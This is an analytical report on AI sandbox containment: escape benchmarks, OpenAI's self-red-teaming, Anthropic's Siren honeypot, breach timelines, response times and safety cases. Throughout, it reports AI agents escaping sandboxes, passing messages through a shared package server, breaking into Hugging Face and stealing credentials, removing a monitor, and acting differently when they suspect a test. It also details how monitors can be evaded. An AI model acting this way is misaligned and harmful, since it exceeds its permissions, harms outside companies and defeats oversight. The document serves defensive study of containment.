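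Developers can still use planted weaknesses to estimate how many unknown ones a sandbox has. In the 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed adding deliberate errors to a program before testing it. If testers find *s* of the *S* planted errors and also *n* genuine ones, the program probably had about *n* × *S* ÷ *s* genuine errors originally. Suppose a developer plants 20 weaknesses in a sandbox, and the attacking models find 16 of them and 4 that nobody planted. The estimate is 4 × 20 ÷ 16 = 5 genuine weaknesses, so one has probably not been found.

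The estimate assumes that planted and genuine weaknesses are equally hard to find. That is doubtful here, because models have read about published flaws during their training. If this makes the planted weaknesses easier to find, more than one genuine weakness remains. The method also fails when testers find no genuine weaknesses, because the estimate is then zero however few of the planted ones they found.

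When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness a task contained, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. The hint helped GPT-5 mainly in the early part of a run. Sandboxes are therefore safer from a model like Opus 4.5 while their flaws are unknown, but this protection ends once someone publishes the flaw or another agent leaves a note about it. A tester can measure the protection by running the same attack with and without the hint.

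The four unintended escapes during the benchmark's development are also evidence about unknown weaknesses, and in some ways better evidence than the scores. In one, Opus 4.5 had access to a prepared exploit for the intended flaw, but it worked out from the kernel's version that an older flaw was also present and used that instead. The container-escape specialists who built the environment had overlooked the older flaw.

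### OpenAI's attack on its own sandbox

After an agent got out through name lookups on 20 September, OpenAI stopped frontier training and set teams of its own models to attack the research environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents the results. The attackers included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unnamed internal model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026). The models in each team worked together towards one of three goals: reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary, or communicating between sandboxes that should have been separate.

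OpenAI reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion would be enough for 2,000 runs at SandboxEscapeBench's largest token budget. The tests ran on isolated copies of the infrastructure, and the agents received its source code and settings, along with documents describing possible weaknesses. An ordinary agent in training would have none of this. OpenAI had no stronger model to attack with, so it gave its best models more information and more time.

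Some of the tests began with the agent already outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine. These tests checked only whether it could then reach the internet. OpenAI had good reason to start there, because agents had reached that position by themselves in July.

| Class of weakness | What OpenAI or others did about it |
|---|---|
| Ways out of virtual machines | Fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and reported them to the makers |
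| Connected services kept for metrics, logging and login | Patched them and tightened their network limits |
| Hidden channels between separate sandboxes | Added monitoring checks for attempts to collaborate |
| A zero-day in the compression tool Brotli | Brotli's developers released updated versions |

The hidden channels ran through hardware or services that the sandboxes shared, including the processor's cache, a storage system, processor time and a store of security certificates. Tom's Hardware reports that in most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents at the channel or given them a protocol for using it, and that most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The tests therefore show that the channels exist, but they are weak evidence that an unguided agent would find them. Starting with guided tests is still right, because a designer has to know that a channel exists before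 anyone can estimate how often agents will use it.

It is less clear what held. OpenAI stated that the agents found no easy route to the internet that the monitors would miss. The agents may still have found difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would have caught. The two kinds of route call for different work, because difficult routes get easier with each new model, while stopping an agent from using an easy route depends entirely on the monitors and whoever responds to their alarms. A tester who followed the sequence above would report separately how many routes the agents found, how many of these the monitors missed, and how much help the agents had.

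Passing such a test does not show that a sandbox will stay secure. OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the two-week pause it announced on 18 August, but the escape through name lookups happened about a month later. Either the August tests missed the fault, or somebody introduced it afterwards.

### Whether a model tries

SandboxEscapeBench and OpenAI's red-teaming both instructed the models to attack. This instruction is meant to ensure that the models always try to escape, so that the test can measure the chance that an attempt succeeds. Most agents are given other tasks and aren't told to escape, so their chance of escape also depends on whether they try.

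GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, while the older GPT-5 escaped in 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But they also found that it gave up before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and expressed some reluctance to go on in about 46% of all its runs. The 27% is probably a lower limit on what GPT-5.2 could do, and a developer who took it as a measure of skill would build too weak a sandbox.

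A test can also give a model an ordinary task and count the runs in which it completes an attack that nobody asked for. Suppose a new model does so in 20% of runs and its predecessor in 5%. These rates alone don't show whether the new model tries more often or succeeds more often when it tries. Both models may have tried in 20% of runs, with the older one succeeding in a quarter of its attempts and the new one in all of them. In that case, the developer needs stronger barriers. Or the two may be equally skilled and the new model may have tried four times as often, in which case the developer needs to change the training or the prompt. Counting failed attempts as well would distinguish the two cases.

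Anthropic's Siren comes closest to measuring an agent's willingness to attempt an escape separately from its skill at escaping. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes making escape deliberately easy so that skill would hardly matter. The test is a honeypot, a trap baited with something useful. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* explains that Anthropic built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and gave each one a configuration mistake or an easily found flaw. Anthropic then gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks, some of which they could not complete without leaving the sandbox. The bait outside was a login credential, a file or an imitation web service that would help with the task. Some prompts stressed urgency or told the agent to search everywhere, but none gave it permission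 to leave. Each weak sandbox sat inside a hardened one with no outside connection.

Across more than 1,700 scenarios run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, the four most recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of cases. They misused what they found, in a way no reasonable reading of the task would allow, in 0.6 to 1.6%. Misuse was much more common in the older models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

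杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, distinguishes the three things Anthropic counted: reaching outside, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Other reports mixed them up. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), on a Russian technology site, gives 0.6 to 1.6% as the share of trials in which the newest models tried to get out. The correct figure for attempts is more than ten times higher. It is also more relevant to a sandbox designer, because every attempt to reach outside puts load on a barrier, whatever the model does afterwards. The misuse figure matters for estimating the harm once a barrier has failed.

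O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested ways to lower these rates. When the system prompt described the sandbox and gave six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed more access, the models reached outside 68 to 96% less often. For the recent models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still went outside in almost a quarter of cases. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The tool is also useful in testing, because an agent that reports a hole instead of using it may reveal a route the designers had not listed.

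These rates do not predict what happens in ordinary work, because nearly all of the scenarios contain both a temptation and an easy way out. Anthropic makes this point too, and adds that prompts are no substitute for configuring and patching the sandbox. Kaviani argues for working on both. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that she told Wired models will keep finding new zero-days even as companies strengthen their systems. If she is right, the chance that an attempt succeeds will be hard to keep low, and containment will depend more on how often models try.

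### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. In Siren, the four recent models raised this possibility in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the top of that range. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that behaved best therefore also suspected a test most often, and Clubic reports that the researchers cannot tell whether their caution came from suspicion or from training.

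A worst-case calculation limits how much of the gap in misuse rates suspicion could explain. No recent model misused what it found in more than 1.6% of scenarios. Even if all of Sonnet 5.5's misuses occurred in the 33% of scenarios where it voiced no suspicion, its misuse rate in those scenarios would be at most 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or about 5%, still far below Mythos 5's 25.8%. But Sonnet 5.5 may have had suspicions it didn't voice, in which case its misuse rate in runs where it suspected nothing could be higher than 5%.

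A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* quotes O’Rahilly as saying that in other experiments Claude seemed to respect limits better when it took the situation as real. The incidents in Irregular's environments, where models attacked real companies while treating the internet as part of a simulation, fit this pattern. If suspicion has the same effect in Siren, the test overstates how often Claude would misbehave in real work.

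The rate a developer should use depends on the sandbox's purpose. A model in an evaluation sandbox is being tested and will often know it, so the barriers have to withstand how it behaves when it suspects a test. For a sandbox in a product, the developer needs to know how the model behaves when it believes the work is real, so the test has to resemble that work closely. One way is to copy real tasks and files. Another is to rerun the same scenario, changing only the clues that suggest a test, and see whether the rate changes.

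### Reading a clean result

When a sandbox test ends without a breach, as many do, the result limits how high the risk could plausibly be but doesn't show that it is close to zero. Suppose a developer sees no breach in 3,000 independent runs. If the chance of a breach per run is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen at least one breach more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound. For *n* runs without a breach, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

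The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate may be much lower. But if the developer then does 100,000 runs, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 breaches.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per run | Breaches this allows in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | About 11,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
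| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |

The first row corresponds to levels 4 and 5 of SandboxEscapeBench, where each model had at most 25 runs, five attempts at each of five tasks. A score of 0% there was compatible with a true success rate of about one in nine. The last row shows the testing needed to demonstrate the target from the discussion of repeated attempts, a 1% total chance of a breach over 100,000 runs. At a dollar a run, this testing would cost about 30 million dollars, and it would fail to demonstrate the target if even one run ended in a breach.

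A short test can easily miss a real problem. Anthropic's July search found about 1 bad run in 23,500, and at that rate a test of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of finding no bad runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks with 100 runs each, and that the task alone decides whether an agent gets out. The developer then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% of tasks instead of 0.1% of runs. If all 3,000 runs had solvable tasks, the clean record is also almost no evidence of how agents will behave on broken ones, which is where agents at OpenAI went looking for help. A clean record from agents working alone is similarly weak evidence if agents will later be able to communicate.

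A developer can get a tighter estimate from the same number of runs by separately measuring the chance that an agent tries to escape and the chance that a try succeeds. Suppose that 3,000 agents are told to escape, all try hard, and none gets out. The upper bound on the chance that a try succeeds is then 1 in 1,000. If a separate test in the style of Siren finds that agents try in 2% of ordinary runs, the estimate per ordinary run falls to 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000, which allows 2 breaches in 100,000 runs instead of 100. This estimate also assumes that agents that try without being told to are no better at escaping than those under instruction, and that the 2% rate holds for real tasks. The agents that try without being told to may well be the most persistent, so the developer should probably allow for a rate several times higher than 1 in 50,000.

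Even this bound stops applying when the model is replaced, because all of the evidence came from the old one. A new model can behave better or worse. Misuse in Siren fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to less than 2% for Mythos 5.2. But the long-running model that worked for an hour to get past its sandbox came after models that would stop and return to the user in the same position. Clean runs by those earlier models, however many there were, had mostly measured how soon the models gave up.

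For this reason, the test sequence has to be cheap enough to repeat. Scripts can check the configuration and invariants every hour, and developers can rerun a stored set of attacks for each new model. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its research environment, and has reserved computing power for this. A developer with less money could run the full attack only when the model, tools or sandbox changes, and stop relying on clean results from before the change.

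## Detecting a breach, stopping the run and limiting the harm

When a barrier fails, the damage depends largely on whether somebody stops the agent in time. The developer has a time budget:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm.

Detection time runs from the first breach until an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Decision time runs from the alert to the order to stop. Stopping time runs from the order until everything the agent started has stopped, including programs it left on other machines. Time to harm runs from the first breach to the first effect the developer wanted to prevent, such as a break-in at another company.

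A developer can measure the first three in drills. An engineer runs a harmless program that imitates a breach, for instance by contacting a forbidden address that the developer owns, and notes when the alert arrives, when somebody orders a stop and when the last connection closes. The staff on duty shouldn't know about the drill in advance, and some drills should happen at night. The slowest result matters more than the average. Even if 20 drills all finish within an hour, up to about 14% of responses could take longer, by the same reasoning as for clean test runs.

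Time to harm is harder to measure because it depends on the agent. The developer can estimate it from attacks on a copy of the sandbox and from past incidents, and should plan for the shortest estimate.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's record of the Hugging Face incident is detailed enough to check against this budget. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
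| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first use the package server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team sees disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that no stop is required |
| 4 July | The package server fails under the agents' activity | Responders open an incident on 5 July and rebuild the server |
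| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | No alert reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool reports unusual use of the package server's accounts | Responders begin to stop the evaluations at 17:37 |

The first signals came more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June the responders correctly identified that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they made the wrong decision about how to respond. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. An agent that attacks things during a hacking test may have looked normal to them.

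According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or what communication between agents meant, although other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, so the repair may have looked more successful than it was.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the incident. That seems fair for the eleven days after 8 July. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. But in May and June people saw what was happening, and better monitoring would only have given them more alerts to set aside. A lack of written procedures was not the problem either, since OpenAI's governance framework already had sections on triage,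 investigation and reporting.

### Are the 30-minute rules fast enough?

In August OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams at any hour if a critical security boundary has likely been violated. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rules cover all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

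The most important change is that an evaluation should now pause unless somebody shows that it's safe to continue. In June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. On 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the evaluations, and agents read 956 stored secrets in the meantime. A 30-minute limit would have paused the evaluations at 12:33, about two hours before that theft.

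Monitoring has to notice the activity before the two half-hours begin, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its frontier training runs. Even if everyone meets their targets, a breach could therefore last up to 90 minutes before anyone orders a pause. Several intervals in the record of the incident are shorter than that.

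| What agents did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From uploading a hostile file to Hugging Face to receiving its internal settings, 11 July | 3 minutes |
| From the first requests to Hugging Face through the web cache to the first file written there, 26 May | 14 minutes |
| From uploading the hostile file to sharing live Hugging Face credentials with other agents, 11 July | 29 minutes |
| From finding a leaked login for an outside storage service to uploading files with it, 9 July | 45 minutes |
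| From reaching the internet to running code in an outside customer's application, 8 to 9 July | 32 hours |
| From reaching the internet to receiving Hugging Face's internal settings, 8 to 11 July | 77 hours |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the July attack because they start from the first breach after the repair. A 90-minute response would have fit well within both intervals. The shorter intervals mostly come from the middle of the attack, when agents already had what they needed. In the May case, agents used a web cache that some of them were allowed to use, so the first unauthorised change to an outside site came almost immediately after the first sign of trouble. No human response would be quick enough in that case, so the cache itself has to refuse requests that change anything.

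Detection has already been faster than the targets. When an agent got out through name lookups in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That total of 18 minutes is still longer than the 14 minutes that agents needed in May.

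OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. These figures do not fit an escape at 00:06 on 8 July, which was 77 hours before the break-in. The replay probably counts from a later event, such as the takeover of a virtual machine on 9 July. If so, the alert would have come after agents had run code in the outside customer's application, which was hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. A replay tests only detection, and OpenAI had improved these monitors after learning what to look for. Outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, so it is safer to treat its published response times as goals than as guarantees.

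The time to harm will probably shrink as models improve. AISI estimated that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. If the time to harm halved at the same rate, it would fall from 32 hours to 90 minutes in about 21 months. Speed and ability may not change at the same rate, and agents that inherit notes from earlier runs could already be much faster. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

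### Stopping a run so that it stays stopped

Suppose each run needs a permission that expires after five minutes. A controller outside the sandbox renews it only while the monitors are working and no serious alarm is open. If a monitor crashes or the engineer on call doesn't answer, the permission lapses and the run pauses. This is a fail-safe default, because the system moves to its safe state when something breaks. If an agent removed its own monitoring module, as one did in October, its permission would lapse and its run would pause.

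In August, OpenAI was still developing a way to terminate its evaluations if staff failed to answer a page. For customers, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, also recommends planning for a failed monitor. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. The practices are voluntary and call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But under such a policy, one faulty monitor could pause thousands of harmless runs. Training runs save their state regularly and can lose little from a pause, but an interrupted evaluation may have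 to start again.

The controller must also be out of the agent's reach. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A stop command that depended on the same store of secrets might have failed when staff needed it. An agent can also disable a safeguard by accident. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that tried to clear stuck programs with a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine. If the command had not timed out, it could have ended a monitor running with the same permissions. It is safer to stop the agent from outside its virtual machine, for example by having the hypervisor suspend the machine and a network switch close its connection, using credentials that no workload can read.

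Staff also have to find everything that needs stopping. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but it was still using the same family of models for other work. It reported that all of that work had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version of the model, which it shut down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt work by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. The tool depends on every run being accurately labelled from the start. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early incident-response framework for AI, dealt with dangerous models that had already reached users. The model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, so developers also need to be able to withdraw models from their own researchers.

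An agent may install programs on machines its developer doesn't control. On Hugging Face's machines, agents installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds. OpenAI could stop the agents that wrote the instructions, but only Hugging Face could remove the script.

A hurried shutdown can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases its memory, so it is better to cut the network first, suspend the machine, copy its memory and disk, and then delete it. Responders should store the copies where no other agent can read them, because agents on 19 July reused key material that earlier agents had left behind. Evidence can also disappear before anyone responds, so the developer has to copy logs to a separate system continuously. According to OpenAI's timeline for 19 July, containers that agents had created were deleted 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs.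 The timeline doesn't specify who deleted them.

Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. The agencies advise developers to check that monitors, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting them. After OpenAI's July restart, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

### What a reactor trip does and does not do

A nuclear plant's protection system starts an emergency shutdown, or trip, without waiting for an operator. Several independent sensors measure each quantity, such as pressure or neutron flux. If enough of their readings pass a set limit, typically two out of four, the system cuts power to the devices that hold the control rods. In a common type of reactor, the rods then fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds. The reactor also trips if the protection system loses power.

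Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false trips without missing many real emergencies. Suppose a sandbox has three independent detectors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week and a 10% chance of missing a real breach. If any two can stop the run, the chance of a false stop is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the chance of missing a breach is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

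Both are much better than one detector, but three detectors built on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Limits that trigger an automatic stop are harder to choose for an AI agent than for a reactor. Engineers know which pressures a reactor can stand, but much of what an agent does is ambiguous even to an expert. Automatic stopping therefore suits signals that have almost no innocent explanation, such as the use of a canary (a fake password or file that no legitimate task would touch) or a connection from a sandbox to an address outside its allowlist. For ambiguous signals, the system can pause the run and let a person decide.

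A trip also doesn't make a reactor safe straight away. Immediately afterwards, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7% of its full-power heat, and it needs cooling for a long time. The reactors at Fukushima lost that cooling. The nearest equivalent in a sandbox is a stolen password, which keeps working after the agent that stole it has stopped.

If a reactor core starts to melt, operators switch to severe accident management. They give up on saving the reactor and try to keep the containment building intact, even if that means deliberately releasing some radioactive gas to lower the pressure. The same change of priorities makes sense when agents control a cluster. Staff should give up on the evaluation and cut off the whole cluster, including every harmless run on it. Because this interrupts so much work, the developer should settle in advance who can order the cutoff without asking anyone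 else. The cutoff also has to work when other systems have failed. At Fukushima, staff struggled to open the vents because the valves normally relied on electricity and compressed air, and some workers had to try opening them by hand in the dark.

### False alarms and tired staff

Suppose agents escape in 10 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor catches 9 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. Staff would spend about 500 hours clearing the false alarms at half an hour each. People who see so many false alarms learn to expect them, and give the rare real one the same quick look as the rest. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and operators could not easily pick out the important ones.

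Pausing first and investigating later shifts much of this burden from people to computers. In the same example, about 1% of runs would pause unnecessarily, which a developer may well accept during testing but would find harder to accept in a product. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's API stops.

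Another remedy is to filter alarms in stages. In OpenAI's system, as NDTV Profit describes it, lightweight detectors first inspect a model's internal activity and are allowed to raise many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can examine the full transcripts before people get involved. If the later stages removed 95% of the false alarms in the example and kept 95% of the real ones, about 1 in 7 of the alarms that reached people would be real. However, the later stages would also discard roughly 1 in 20 of the breaches the first stage had caught.

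OpenAI also randomly selects 5% of the activity that the first stage clears and sends it for further review. This has a 1 in 20 chance of catching any single missed breach, but if the first stage missed 20 breaches, it would have a 64% chance of catching at least one. The sample is therefore more useful for measuring how much the first stage misses than for stopping a particular agent. Activity from frontier training runs skips the first stage and goes directly to the AI reviewer.

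Developers will always be tempted to make a noisy monitor less sensitive. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI deliberately made its first controls on one long-running model strict and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is reasonable, but each adjustment can make the monitor miss a real breach. Rerunning a stored set of planted breaches after every change would show whether the monitor still catches them.

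Some warning signs are meaningful only in combination. Chetan Arora of Monash University, quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, argues that a monitor should treat an agent trying another way after being refused access as a red flag. An OpenAI agent did this on an Australian government website while gathering public data on medical spending. But agents also try another way when a download fails, so an alarm on every retry would produce too many false alarms. It seems better to count retries against the same boundary and add them up across runs. Arora also warns that slow, persistent attempts may never trigger an alarm, and that coordination between agents may be visible only when they are monitored as a group.

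### Limiting the harm once a barrier has failed

Even a fast response leaves an agent some time to act freely, and the design of the surrounding systems determines how much it can do in that time. Short-lived credentials help most against old leaks. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, and all of them would have been useless if they had expired an hour after their owners created them. The day before, OpenAI's package server had issued agents access tokens that were valid for a year.

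An expiry time doesn't help if agents can make new credentials. On 13 July agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its administrators' tokens, and could then produce new tokens at any time. A designer can keep such a key in a separate device that signs approved requests but never gives out the key. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends that each agent have its own short-lived credential that staff can revoke. Separate credentials also make it easier to decide to stop a run, because revoking a login that thousands of runs share interrupts all of them, which gives a responder a reason to hesitate.

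Shared writable storage helps agents coordinate, and it also makes the clean-up longer. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If each run has its own storage, which the system deletes when the run ends, responders have much less to find.

Segmentation divides a network into parts so that control of one part gives no access to the others. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential let an agent list about 54 destinations in the company's systems. OpenAI's 956 secrets suggest the same weakness, since a single service is unlikely to need that many. If a service used 20 secrets, for example, and could read no others, an agent that took over the service would get only those 20, and staff would know which ones to replace.

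Outsiders need to be told about a breach so that they can protect themselves. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company the same day. But OpenAI had taken more than a week to detect the theft, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Other delays have been much longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The article's writer helps run a security company that sells incident response, but the complaint about delay seems justified.

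Part of the delay comes from the amount of material to review. The Indian Express puts the cost of OpenAI's review of past activity at more than $500,000 a day. But a developer can tell a company which credential has leaked as soon as it discovers the leak, even if the review is unfinished, and explain later how it happened.

The agencies' practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies also ask developers to share near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker caused by feeding the agent malicious instructions. The exclusion may be useful for statistics, but it should not affect the response, because nobody knows the cause when the alarm goes off, and the affected company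 has to replace its passwords either way.

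## Judging whether a sandbox is safe enough to use

Before an evaluation or training run starts, someone has to decide whether the sandbox is safe enough for it. That person may have a list of invariants, a fault tree, hundreds of test results and a log of drills, and still not know whether they justify going ahead. In nuclear power and several other industries, companies bring this kind of material together in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They quote a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

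In practice, "safe" means safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates with posing no unacceptable risk. A developer therefore also has to state how much risk it accepts.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no run can reach the internet". Evidence is something another person can check, such as a record of test connections that failed. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. If no agent escaped in 3,000 test runs, that supports the claim that the sandbox will hold next month only if next month's agents are no more capable, their tasks are similar, and agents tried to escape in enough of the test runs. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI example with evidence listed directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack,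 and no argument connecting the two.

Engineers usually start from one top claim and split it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to test. It helps to write what would defeat each subclaim next to it, because people building a case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

### A containment case for one evaluation

Suppose a developer plans 1,000 runs of up to four hours each to measure how well a model writes software, using tasks with known solutions. Each run has its own container inside its own virtual machine, and gets its software from a mirror that holds approved packages and cannot open outside connections. The figures are invented.

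The top claim is that the chance of serious harm to anyone outside the developer's evaluation cluster is below 1% over the whole evaluation. The developer chose this limit before testing began.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of connections leads from a run to the internet | A map drawn from the live settings, and hourly test connections from the container, the virtual machine and the mirror | A service missing from the map, such as name lookups |
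| This model is very unlikely to break out within four hours | The same model failed in all 3,000 attempts when told to escape and given a plan of the sandbox. In 300 ordinary tasks on a deliberately weak copy, it never tried to leave | A broken task, a new tool, or a newly published flaw |
| Runs cannot help one another | Markers planted in one run never appeared in another, and each run has its own credential and storage | A channel the markers did not test, such as the shared processor's cache |
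| Any breach ends within ten minutes | The slowest of 60 unannounced drills took eight minutes | An agent that controls the monitor or the stop command, or one that does harm in less than ten minutes |

The argument for the 1% limit rests on two 95% upper bounds. After 3,000 failed attempts, the bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1 in 1,000. After 300 ordinary tasks with no attempts, the bound on the chance that an agent tries is 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per run, or just under 1% over 1,000 runs.

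A reviewer should question this argument more than the test results. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so there is up to about a 10% chance that at least one is. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which would be false if they shared a flaw. The drills suggest that at most 5% of responses would take longer than ten minutes, but the developer does not use this result to calculate the 1%, because an agent skilled enough to leave the sandbox is also more likely than most to disable the monitor. The developer keeps the last subclaim in case the others are wrong.

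The case expires after 60 days, or immediately if the model, its tools, its tasks or its time limit change, if somebody publishes a flaw in any component, if a check in the assumption register fails, or if an alert remains unexplained for a day. The runs then stop until the developer revises the case. A second evaluation of 1,000 runs would also need a new case, even in the same sandbox, because the total risk could reach 2%.

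### When a case only confirms a decision

In September 2006, leaking fuel caused a fire that destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

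Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI could fall into what safety engineers call "paper safety" by relying on tests of a finished model. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, so its findings can still change what the engineers build. They also object to splitting the work into separate parts, such as a "pretraining safety case", because early choices affect later risks. They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in other industries. This justification only works if AI developers adopt the methods that produced that record.

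The critique is convincing about timing. But the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that knew the method well, so following established practice more closely would not by itself prevent safety cases that show a system is safe only on paper.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

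A practical test of either view is whether a case could have gone against the project. If the developer sets the acceptable risk and the conditions that would defeat the case before testing, some results will force it to stop. A developer whose cases have never stopped anything is probably writing them for show. OpenAI has stopped at least one release. The newsletter writer thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead without permission. Refusing to restart a training run may be harder than cancelling a release.

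### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent got out through the name-lookup service, OpenAI published guidelines for judging its own training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It treats a full safety case as a higher standard, "an aspirational north star", and acknowledges that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

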